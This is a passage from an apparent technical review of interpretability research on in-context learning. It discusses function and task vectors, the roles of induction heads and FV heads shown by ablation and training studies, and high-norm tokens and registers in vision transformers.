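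$$W'' = \Big(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top},$$

which has rank one however many examples went into it.

One example is a task that swaps two perpendicular unit vectors, $e_1$ and $e_2$. With both examples in the prompt, $W'$ is proportional to $e_2 e_1^\top + e_1 e_2^\top$ and swaps the two vectors correctly. The combined example has the input $\beta_1 e_1 + \beta_2 e_2$ and the answer $\beta_1 e_2 + \beta_2 e_1$. For the query $e_1$, the prediction is $\beta_1(\beta_1 e_2 + \beta_2 e_1)$, which points along $e_2$ only if $\beta_2 = 0$. But with $\beta_2 = 0$, the prediction for $e_2$ is zero, so no choice of weights gets both directions right.

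More generally, a rank-one matrix can map $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. All outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix to $y$ then gives $c^2 x$, which equals $x$ only if $c$ is 1 or −1.

To test this prediction in Llama-7B, the researchers mixed each task with its reverse. A prompt might contain "a → A", "B → b" and "c → C", so the model must switch the case of each letter. The next table lists accuracy first with ten examples in the prompt and then with a task vector.

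| Task | Forwards | Backwards | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| Present to past tense | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| English to French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |

The letter task is the clearest case because ordinary prompting still scored 1.00 when the directions were mixed. With the task vector, the model usually produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. For past tenses and French, ordinary prompting also dropped, to just over one half, so not all of the errors there can be attributed to the vector. The vector still worked for copying letters (0.98) and antonyms (0.73), which the researchers attribute to the two exceptions, $y = x$ and $y = -x$.

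Taken literally, however, the theory rules out two tasks that Llama's task vectors performed, capitalizing letters and copying them. A rank-one matrix cannot turn 26 letters with unrelated vectors into 26 different capitals. It cannot even copy them, because the exception for $y = x$ covers one pair at a time and copying every letter requires a matrix of high rank. A language model already has the capital letters stored in its weights, so the vector only has to select an operation. The mixed tasks would also fail if one vector selected one direction and the model applied it to every query. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the predicted failures occur than that rank causes them.

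The vector is also not interchangeable with an ordinary example. In Llama-13B, one real example gave 56.2% on word-form tasks such as plurals, while a task vector with no examples gave 85.2%. On factual knowledge the two were about equal, at 69.5% and 68.8%. These results can still fit the conjecture, since the combined example draws on ten real ones, but then "one demonstration" describes only the vector's form, not how much it helps.

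Several vectors might help if one is too little for a mixed task. With four examples in the prompt, Llama-13B scored 67.2% on the mixed tasks, 70.4% with a task vector at the final arrow, and 72.5% with a different vector at every arrow. Each vector came from a separate prompt, so the last condition also used information from more examples. On translation and word forms, the extra vectors often made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

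### The same concept in another format

A vector that represented only the antonym relation should be the same for open and multiple-choice questions. Opiełka and colleagues compared vectors for seven relations, which they call concepts, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English.

Function vectors grouped mainly by format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open and multiple-choice questions. The grouping persisted when the model had to answer with a word, so the use of letters as multiple-choice answers does not alone explain it. Todd and colleagues' vectors worked in 20 other layouts, but all were variants of an open question followed by an answer.

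To find vectors that depend less on format, Opiełka and colleagues took each head's outputs on 1,050 prompts and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. They then made a second table with 1 for pairs that share a concept and 0 for all others. A head's concept score is the rank correlation between the two tables,

$$\rho_h = \mathrm{Spearman}\big(\cos(a_h(p_i), a_h(p_j)),\; \mathbf{1}[\text{same concept}]\big), \quad i > j.$$

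Adding up the outputs of the heads with the highest scores gives a concept vector, which encodes a relation between words. Despite its name, it need not come from the concept induction heads that copy a word's meaning. Concept vectors still contained some information about format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 within a question type.

The two kinds of vector also had different effects on prompts that mix two tasks. In one example, three antonym pairs and two translations into French precede the word "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49% to the first token of the French translation and 2% to the antonym, "sweet". The table shows the largest increases in token probability, in percentage points, after adding antonym vectors from each format.

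| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French antonyms, and the one from multiple choice favoured the bracket that precedes an answer letter. The concept vector favoured the English antonym in both cases. When the prompt was in Spanish, a concept vector from English examples favoured the Spanish antonym, so it apparently strengthened the antonym relation while the prompt determined the language.

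Concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format. They did almost nothing without examples in the prompt, so they can strengthen a task already present but do not supply one. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether concept heads detect the task for the function vector heads or form an independent backup. They also applied these vectors more strongly than Todd and colleagues did, adding up the outputs of one to five heads and multiplying the result by 10 or 15.

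Function vectors from different formats can have something useful in common even when they are nearly orthogonal. Patching the best head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open English questions with corrupted examples raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.23, while the reverse patch raised it by only 0.02. The strongest heads in these tests were mostly the usual FV heads and never the top concept heads. A small shared component could produce this effect while contributing little to the cosine similarity, because so much of each vector reflects the format.

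Bu and colleagues' theory assigns one vector to each task. Opiełka and colleagues consider it incomplete because the vectors they measured depend on both the task and the format.

### Where in the prompt the representation exists

A format-free code for a task might also be present throughout the prompt once the model has seen enough examples. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, searched for one at different tokens in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. Each example in their prompts had a question line starting with "Q:" and an answer line starting with "A:". They patched the residual stream at each of these format tokens into the same token of a prompt without examples.

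Patching worked reliably only at the colon after "A", the last token before the answer. At the other format tokens, accuracy was close to zero for most tasks. Yet a linear classifier could identify almost perfectly, from any of these tokens, which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. This may partly reflect differences in vocabulary between tasks, but the classifier's accuracy stayed high on nine list tasks that share the same words. Information about the task is therefore present at many tokens where patching it does not make the model perform the task.

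The separation is incomplete. Li and colleagues partly restored performance on some tasks by moving the stream at the colon after "Q" to the colon after "A". A classifier trained only on the other tokens also recognised every simple task at the final colon, and was about 75 to 80% accurate on the harder list tasks. The information at different tokens evidently overlaps, even though it normally triggers the task at only one of them.

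As the number of examples in the prompt increased, vectors taken from the final colon restored more of the task, roughly matching the rise in the model's own few-shot accuracy. The exceptions were two tasks in which Gemma models had to count the colours or the fruits among three words. The models' accuracy improved with more examples, but vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. Counting may require the model to track intermediate results across several tokens or layers, which a patch at one position does not reproduce.

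A function vector can also fail when the answer has several parts. In one task, the question "opponent, iDisk" requires the answer "ally, Apple", an antonym followed by a company. The vector from the final colon triggered the antonym but not the company. On some other tasks, such as certain list operations, one vector was enough for the whole answer, so length alone does not explain the failure.

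Li and colleagues then patched the comma that precedes a later part of the answer. A vector from the colon had almost no effect there, leaving accuracy below 0.5%. A vector from the matching comma in a prompt with examples raised accuracy on the next part to 20–46%, depending on the model, but accuracy on any remaining parts stayed below 2%. The model seems to prepare each part shortly before producing it. Accuracy on the next part was still lower than for the same tasks on their own, so the comma probably holds only some of the necessary information.

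Patching in a task vector at a single token and layer may delete information that a complex task needs, but function vectors are added without deleting anything and had the same limits in Qwen3. In Gemma 3, function vectors did not trigger tasks at all, even though task vectors did. Li and colleagues suspect that Gemma's rescaling and the growing norm of its residual stream make the added vector too weak. A function vector can therefore fail because of how it is inserted, as well as because of how the model represents the task.

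A function vector can therefore trigger a task without being a general representation of it. It only needs to contain enough information to start the right computation in later layers, at the right token and in a prompt similar enough to those it was extracted from.

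## Which attention heads few-shot learning depends on

A function vector can make a model perform a task, but this does not show that the model relies on FV heads when it learns a task from examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads, an earlier candidate, might account for most in-context learning in Transformers of any size. Later ablation studies found that few-shot learning depends heavily on a small share of a model's heads, but they reached different conclusions about which ones.

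### Two changes at the same point in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 language models through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. All the standard models with more than one layer changed abruptly within roughly the first 5 billion training tokens. The token-loss difference jumped, induction heads appeared, and the training loss briefly fell faster. Standard one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

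The changes in individual predictions fit the same explanation. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that copies whatever followed the current token last time would cause both changes.

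For the large models, the timing is only approximate. The researchers saved each model 14 or 15 times, with the number of training steps mostly doubling between saves, so one change could have happened well before the other. The timing of the sudden change is also better evidence about that point in training than about the finished model, because other mechanisms may develop later while the token-loss difference stays level.

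### Shifting the jump with a different architecture

If induction heads cause the jump, making them easier to form should bring it forward. An induction head needs keys that contain the preceding token, which normally takes an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues removed this requirement by letting each head mix every key with the key one position back:

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

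Here $\alpha$ is a learned parameter of the head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the key at "cat" in "the cat" represents "the", so a single layer can attend to the token that followed an earlier "the".

With this change, one-layer models also went through the jump, and two-layer models reached it earlier. This helps answer the objection to the timing evidence that models may be learning to combine attention layers in general at that point. A one-layer model has no other attention layers to combine, so its jump cannot depend on that ability. Mixed keys might still help other heads that use the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump, since larger models may use other mechanisms as well.

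### Removing heads from small models

The most direct evidence comes from models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer. Olsson and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and kept all attention patterns as they were in the intact model. This measures the effect of the content a head writes but excludes any effect on where later heads attend, which is how a previous-token head contributes.

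In models without feed-forward blocks, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the jump to the end of training. Removing most of the other heads increased the difference. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. If removing heads damages the model's general knowledge, the context can contribute more, so the difference can grow even though the model gets worse.

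In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes how his group replaced an induction head's attention scores in two-layer models with a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the head. A rule that also matched two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. Most of the head's contribution therefore came from copying after an exact match, as the definition requires.

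Feed-forward blocks make ablations harder to interpret because the heads' contributions are no longer additive. Removing a head can push later neurons out of their normal range even if the head had no meaningful role. In one six-layer model, removing a lone induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference, which the researchers could not explain. They did not ablate heads in the larger models because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the model does.

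Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

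The argument about large models therefore depends on extrapolation from small ones. The training curves of large and small models look much alike, which Olsson and colleagues take as evidence against a change of mechanism. But they acknowledge that the curves could hide such a change, because larger models have more heads and other combinations of heads could form at the same time as induction heads.

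Another reason for doubt is that the token-loss difference is a poor guide to few-shot ability, which improves with model size. After the jump, the difference is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the tokens that the measure compares.

### Few-shot tests in larger models

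In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) measured few-shot accuracy directly in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). In each model, they took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores and replaced their outputs with averages from ordinary text. For comparison, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

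Some of the tasks use arbitrary labels, so the model has to learn the rule from the prompt. In one, a sequence of four letters is labelled "Foo" if it repeats a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it is random. In another, "Foo" marks a fruit followed by an animal ("fig panda") and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession ("couch soldier"). A harder version has four kinds of word pair and four labels. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, with 10 examples for the two-label tasks and 20 for the four-label task.

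| Model and task | Intact | Without 1% induction | Without 1% random | Without 3% induction | Without 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
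| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

About ten heads account for most of Llama's ability to recognise repeated letters, and with about 30 heads removed, it does no better than guessing. In the two-label word task, no example shared a word with the query in the same role, so if the query was "mango shark", "mango monkey" could not be an example. The heads that matter in this task must therefore do more than match the query's words to identical earlier ones.

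For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. Removing the 1% of Llama's heads with the highest induction scores reduced this benefit by 63.8% when the task was to distinguish subjective from objective sentences, compared with 11.8% for random heads. For sentiment, the reduction was 113%, so the model did slightly worse with examples than without them. Subtracting accuracy without examples helps control for damage to the model's general ability, which should lower both figures. Hate speech detection was an exception in Llama. In InternLM2, removing a random 3% of heads reduced the benefit on one task more than removing induction heads did, partly because accuracy without examples had gone up.

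Crosbie and Shutova also kept the heads in place and blocked only the attention pattern expected of an induction head. At a colon, for example, a blocked head could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. On repeated letters, blocking this pattern in 3% of the heads lowered accuracy to 58.7% in Llama and 61.2% in InternLM2. In InternLM2, accuracy fell further than when the same heads were ablated. They infer that the heads depend on the induction pattern.

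However, FV heads also attend from the last token to the answers in the examples, so blocking that attention would disable an FV head too. The greater damage in InternLM2 is not clear evidence for induction either. A blocked head's attention weights must still sum to one, and its resulting output may disrupt later layers more than an average output would.

### Separating induction heads from FV heads

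Yin and Steinhardt tested whether heads with high induction scores matter for few-shot learning because they perform induction or because some of them are also FV heads. They studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 (7B), with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to calculate each head's FV score, which measures its causal effect on few-shot answers, and ablated heads on 19 other tasks.

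Yin and Steinhardt treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and the FV heads. The two sets had no head in common in seven of the twelve models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. Zero overlap is unremarkable for such small sets, because two random sets of 20 heads in a 1,024-head model share only 0.4 heads on average, and in the smallest model, with 48 heads, each set contains a single head. The scores are still related. In most models, FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads were about as high for FV score.

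Because of this correlation, an ordinary ablation cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of head. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some with high FV scores, and more of them as the ablation grows. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second set of ablations "with exclusion". They removed the $n$ heads with the highest induction scores among those outside the top 2% for FV score. They chose which FV heads to remove in the same way, excluding the top 2% for induction score.

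Without exclusion, removing FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, which in turn lowered it more than removing random heads. The gap between FV and induction heads narrowed as the share of heads removed rose towards 20%. With exclusion, removing FV heads still lowered accuracy sharply, but in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered it only about as much as removing random heads. The findings held when the researchers instead set head outputs to zero or replaced them with the output of a different head.

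In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects. Its FV scores were very low, so the model may be too small to have developed FV heads. This limits how far one can extrapolate from small models, where Olsson and colleagues had their best evidence.

Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude FV heads from their ablations, so their results are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's. Some of the ten or so heads that Llama depends on for repeated letters could be both induction heads and FV heads. The tasks may also matter, because copying is more useful when every answer is a label already in the prompt than when the task is to translate a new word. Ablating induction heads on the Foo and Bar tasks, while excluding those that are also FV heads, would help to separate these explanations.

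The comparison also favors FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected FV heads by their effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads by where those heads attend on random tokens. The first method would be expected to find heads that matter for few-shot answers, even on new tasks. Wang's ablations showed that a high induction score is a weak guide to a head's importance even for copying. The comparison would be fairer if induction heads were selected by their causal effect on copying.

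### The other measure gives a different answer

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with exclusion, this time measuring the token-loss difference. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. In models with 345 million parameters or more, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. They conclude that their results disagree with earlier work mainly because the two metrics measure different things.

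A hypothetical example shows how the measures can disagree. If removing FV heads raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the token-loss difference does not change. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.15 at the 500th, the difference falls by 0.1. The second ablation looks more harmful by this measure, even though it raises the loss less at both positions.

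Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed 9% of the heads in an ordinary trained 36-layer model and measured the loss at every position of 4,096-token texts. Removing FV heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text. But removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more, because the resulting increase in loss grew with position, while the increase from removing FV heads largely levelled off.

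That study also found that few-shot performance improved during training, but the token-loss difference declined because the models improved more on early tokens than on late ones. So even a good ablation showing that induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference is weak evidence about few-shot learning.

### When the two kinds of head appear

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads of the seven Pythia models across eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores soon levelled off or fell slightly. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, long before FV heads did, so something other than FV heads must have produced the early gains. Induction heads are an obvious candidate, but a model learns many other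 things at that stage.

Many of the heads that became FV heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction, and they offer two conjectures to explain this pattern.

One hypothesis is that induction heads are an early version of function vector (FV) heads. On this view, induction is simpler to learn and gives the model a starting point, and some heads later replace it with a more effective mechanism. This fits the findings that induction heads appear earlier in training, that FV heads lie in slightly deeper layers, and that removing pure induction heads from the trained model has only a small effect. It does not explain why some FV heads never had a high induction score.

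The absence of reverse transitions, from FV head to induction head, is weaker evidence than it seems. Induction heads formed long before step 16,000, and almost no head had a high FV score before that step, so heads had little opportunity to go through the two stages in the opposite order. A short-lived stage could also have fallen between the eight checkpoints.

The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head that can perform induction would then have a lower induction score because it also does other things. This would explain the correlation between induction and FV scores. Yin and Steinhardt object that FV heads without a high induction score should then matter less, but removing them considerably harms few-shot learning.

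That objection depends on the induction score detecting every kind of induction, but the score tests only exact repetition of random tokens. Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction heads, which predict the next item by its role, are largely the same heads as the FV heads, but their scores barely correlate with literal prefix matching. A head's induction score could therefore fall while the head continues to do something similar at a more abstract level. In that case, the two conjectures would partly describe the same development.

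These experiments do not directly test either conjecture, because watching heads change does not show that the early stage is necessary. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training and checking whether FV heads still develop.

### Models that reuse their layers

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how a model gets its depth. Kapl and colleagues compared the ordinary 36-layer model with two others trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The grown model started with four layers and repeatedly copied its middle four until it had 36, after which each copy trained independently. The looped model had 28 different layers and ran eight of them twice in every pass.

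Copying layers also copies their induction heads. Of the twelve heads with the highest induction scores in the finished grown model, ten descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. The strongest FV heads developed later, and six of the top twelve descended from two other ancestors. At least in this model, then, the ancestors that produced the most top FV heads were different from those that produced the most top induction heads, although the FV ancestors may also have performed some induction early on.

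The ablations followed Yin and Steinhardt's method with exclusion and removed between 1% and 20% of the heads.

| What Kapl and colleagues measured | Ordinary model | Grown and looped models |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot performance | FV heads matter more | FV heads matter more, but induction heads matter more than in the ordinary model |
| Token-loss difference | Induction heads matter more | Induction heads matter more, by a larger amount than in the ordinary model |
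| Loss late in a text | FV heads matter more | Induction heads matter more |

The greater reliance on induction heads appeared when the researchers removed larger shares of the heads. FV heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks in all three models, which supports Yin and Steinhardt's main point. Reusing layers made induction heads more important even though the training data and the final number of layer applications were the same, so their small role is not a fixed property of Transformers of this size.

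Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. In the few-shot tests, they replaced the heads' outputs only at the last token of the prompt and while the model generated its answer. If induction heads help the model process the examples earlier in the prompt, these tests would not detect it. In the token-loss tests, they replaced the outputs at every position.

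### Backup heads and general damage

Backup heads can hide the importance of the heads they replace, as Olsson and colleagues also warn. This weakens Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion about induction heads more than their conclusion about FV heads, which is based on a large effect.

Exclusion leaves the top 2% of FV heads in place, and these tend to have high induction scores. They may therefore be the heads best able to take over some of the copying when the other induction heads are removed. If they do, few-shot accuracy would hold up even though the model normally uses the removed heads.

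Yin and Steinhardt's ablations give two reasons to doubt that other heads completely take over from the removed ones. They removed up to 20% of all heads, which should include many potential backups. The same ablation also reduced the token-loss difference in models with 345 million parameters or more, so the remaining heads did not fully compensate. But as models grew, that effect shrank relative to the effect of removing FV heads. Larger models could depend less on induction or have more spare heads, and the ablations cannot show which explanation is correct.

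Removing FV heads may lower few-shot accuracy partly by damaging the model in general. In Kapl and colleagues' models, removing them raised the loss on ordinary text more than removing induction heads did, starting shortly after the first few tokens. There is little context to learn from at that point, so FV heads evidently affect more than in-context learning. Crosbie and Shutova's control, which subtracts the accuracy measured without examples, would help to separate general damage from damage to few-shot learning.

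Removing the two groups separately and then together would test more directly whether they back each other up. If each can replace the other, removing both should do much more damage than the sum of the separate effects. Wang found this pattern in GPT-2 small among the heads that supply induction heads with information.

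## High-norm tokens in vision transformers

In vision transformers, vector length is concentrated in a few high-norm tokens, which is a different kind of concentration from that of induction heads and FV heads. Researchers noticed these tokens because they interfere with a common method of inspecting vision models, and have since traced them to a handful of neurons. The models take an image as input and receive no worked examples, so the findings bear on in-context learning only by analogy.

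### Patches, the class token and attention maps

A vision transformer typically divides an image into square patches 14 or 16 pixels wide. With 14-pixel patches, an image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 256 patch tokens. The model also receives a class token, which does not correspond to any part of the image. Every token can attend to every other, unlike in most language models.

After the last layer, the class token's vector represents the whole image and can be used for classification. The patch vectors are used for dense tasks, which need an answer for every location, such as segmentation (labeling the object or surface at each pixel) and depth estimation.

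An attention map shows how much attention the class token gives each patch in the last layer, usually averaged over heads. In DINO, a 2021 model trained on images without labels, the map largely follows the objects in the picture. This makes the model easier to interpret, and methods such as LOST use its internal vectors to locate objects without human labels. LOST works poorly with DINO's successor, DINOv2, whose attention maps contain bright spots in empty parts of the background.

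### A few patches with very long vectors

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found similar spots in DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, and OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Of the models they examined, only the original DINO had none.

Darcet and colleagues did most of their analysis on DINOv2-g, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 40 layers. The spots coincided with patches whose output vectors had a norm (length) roughly ten times that of the others. Most patches had norms between 0 and 100, while a small separate group lay far above that range. They therefore set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of tokens exceeded it, or about six in an image with 256 patches.

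The high-norm tokens separated from the rest around layer 15. They appeared only after a third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them.

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first layer. The patches that later became high-norm closely resembled their neighbours, as patches of plain background do. They were also more common near the edges of the image, which the researchers attribute to people taking photographs with the object in the middle and background around it.

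### What the long vectors contain

A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a property from a network's vectors while the network stays fixed. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information about that property.

Darcet and colleagues first used probes to test how much local information patch vectors hold. One probe identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from normal vectors and 22.8% of the time from high-norm ones. Its average distance from the true position was 0.79 for normal vectors and 5.09 for high-norm ones. A second probe reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for normal vectors and 25.23 for high-norm ones.

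They then tested for information about the whole image by training a classifier on a single randomly chosen token. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on five of the 14 data sets.

| Data set | Normal patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 73.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
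| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

A single high-norm patch, usually from the background, identifies an aircraft almost as well as the class token does. High-norm patches have a much smaller advantage over normal patches on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

Darcet and colleagues propose that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their local content and use the corresponding tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. This is an interpretation of the probe results, which show that the vectors contain information about the whole image, but not that other tokens retrieve it or that the model needs it there.

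### Registers

If the model repurposes patch tokens because it lacks spare ones, adding spare tokens should prevent this. Darcet and colleagues added registers to the input, which are extra tokens whose starting vectors are learned in training and are the same for every image. The model discards them after the last layer. The Memory Transformer, a 2020 design, had already used such tokens in language tasks.

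Darcet et al. trained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with and without four registers. With registers, none of the three models had high-norm patches. DINOv2 still had high-norm vectors, but only in the registers. In a DINOv2 model with a single register, a classifier using only that register recognised aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% achieved using high-norm patches in the model without registers.

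The next table shows each model's results without and then with registers. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, and the object discovery score is the percentage of images in which LOST locates an object correctly.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYUd) | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 / 84.7 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 0.511 / 0.512 | 11.7 / 27.1 |
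| OpenCLIP | 78.2 / 78.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 38.8 / 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 / 84.8 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 0.378 / 0.366 | 35.3 / 55.4 |

The large gains are in object discovery. LOST starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others and expands from there, so a few abnormal background patches can cause errors. Even with registers, DINOv2 scored below the 61.9 reported for the original DINO.

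Registers removed OpenCLIP's high-norm patches too, but the model did slightly worse at object discovery with registers than without. For this model, LOST used the value vectors from an attention layer. Darcet and colleagues found that the abnormal patches stood out in the keys and queries but not in the values, so the value matrix apparently filters them out. Sink tokens in language models show a similar contrast.

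One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from DINOv2's attention maps. In tests with up to 16 registers, adding more than one still improved ImageNet accuracy, so registers may help in other ways too. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation.

### The neurons behind the long vectors

Adding registers requires training a new model from scratch. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that creates high-norm tokens so they could control it in existing models.

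The longest patch vector in the base-size OpenCLIP model was measured after each attention and feed-forward block on 1,000 ImageNet images. Its norm jumped after the feed-forward block of layer 6. Only after that jump did the class token begin to attend heavily to single patches, known as attention sinks. DINOv2-L, which has 24 layers, showed the same sequence starting at layer 17.

Within OpenCLIP's layer 6, fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the patch with the longest vector. In DINOv2-L there were fewer than 25. These neurons were active at all the high-norm positions in an image and almost nowhere else. To find such neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues ranked each neuron $n$ by its average activation at high-norm positions,

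$$r_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|O_i|} \sum_{p \in O_i} a_n(i, p),$$

where $M$ is the number of images, $O_i$ is the set of high-norm positions in image $i$, and $a_n(i,p)$ is the neuron's activation at position $p$. They call the neurons with the highest averages register neurons, and used the top 10 in OpenCLIP and the top 45 in DINOv2-L.

A high average shows only that the neurons and the high-norm vectors occur together, so Jiang and colleagues tested for causation. They took each register neuron's highest activation in the image, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then had a high-norm vector and received the class token's attention, while the other patches lost both. They also used this method to arrange high-norm patches in the shape of a heart.

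The same intervention on random neurons in OpenCLIP had little effect, even when they were given the register neurons' large activations. So the direction a neuron writes in must matter, as well as how active it is. The register neurons' output weights were large in the same few coordinates, which resembles the massive activations in language models.

This control over position lets researchers add a register to a model that is already trained. Jiang and colleagues appended a token of zeros and moved the register neurons' activations to it. The next table compares this test-time register with trained registers in DINOv2-L.

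| Test | Original model | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation (ADE20k) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (NYUd) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Object discovery (VOC 2007) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |

The original model and the one with a test-time register have the same weights, so any difference between them comes from moving the activations. The model with trained registers was trained separately, and Jiang and colleagues note that its slightly higher ImageNet accuracy could be due to chance. In object discovery, the test-time register provided almost all the benefit of trained ones. OpenCLIP gained almost nothing from the test-time register (30.8 to 30.9), as with trained registers.

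Cleaner attention maps did not improve every measure. When Jiang and colleagues converted the maps into outlines of the main object, the version of DINOv2 with trained registers had a lower overlap score than the original (33.9 compared with 38.3), although it classified more pixels correctly. Adding a test-time register to the original raised its overlap score slightly, to 38.9.

OpenCLIP evidently depends on the register neurons' activations, but they don't have to be at an image patch. When Jiang and colleagues set these neurons to zero everywhere, the model's accuracy at matching ImageNet photographs to category names dropped by about 20%. When they moved the activations to the extra token instead, accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

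Another experiment supports the claim that high-norm patches lose their local content. Text written across an object can mislead CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, into naming the text instead of the object. This happened on 50.5% of about 1,000 such images. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm vectors onto the patches containing the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text (7.6%). Unlike a probe, this intervention shows that the change in content affects the model's answer.

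### High-norm patches at 7 billion parameters

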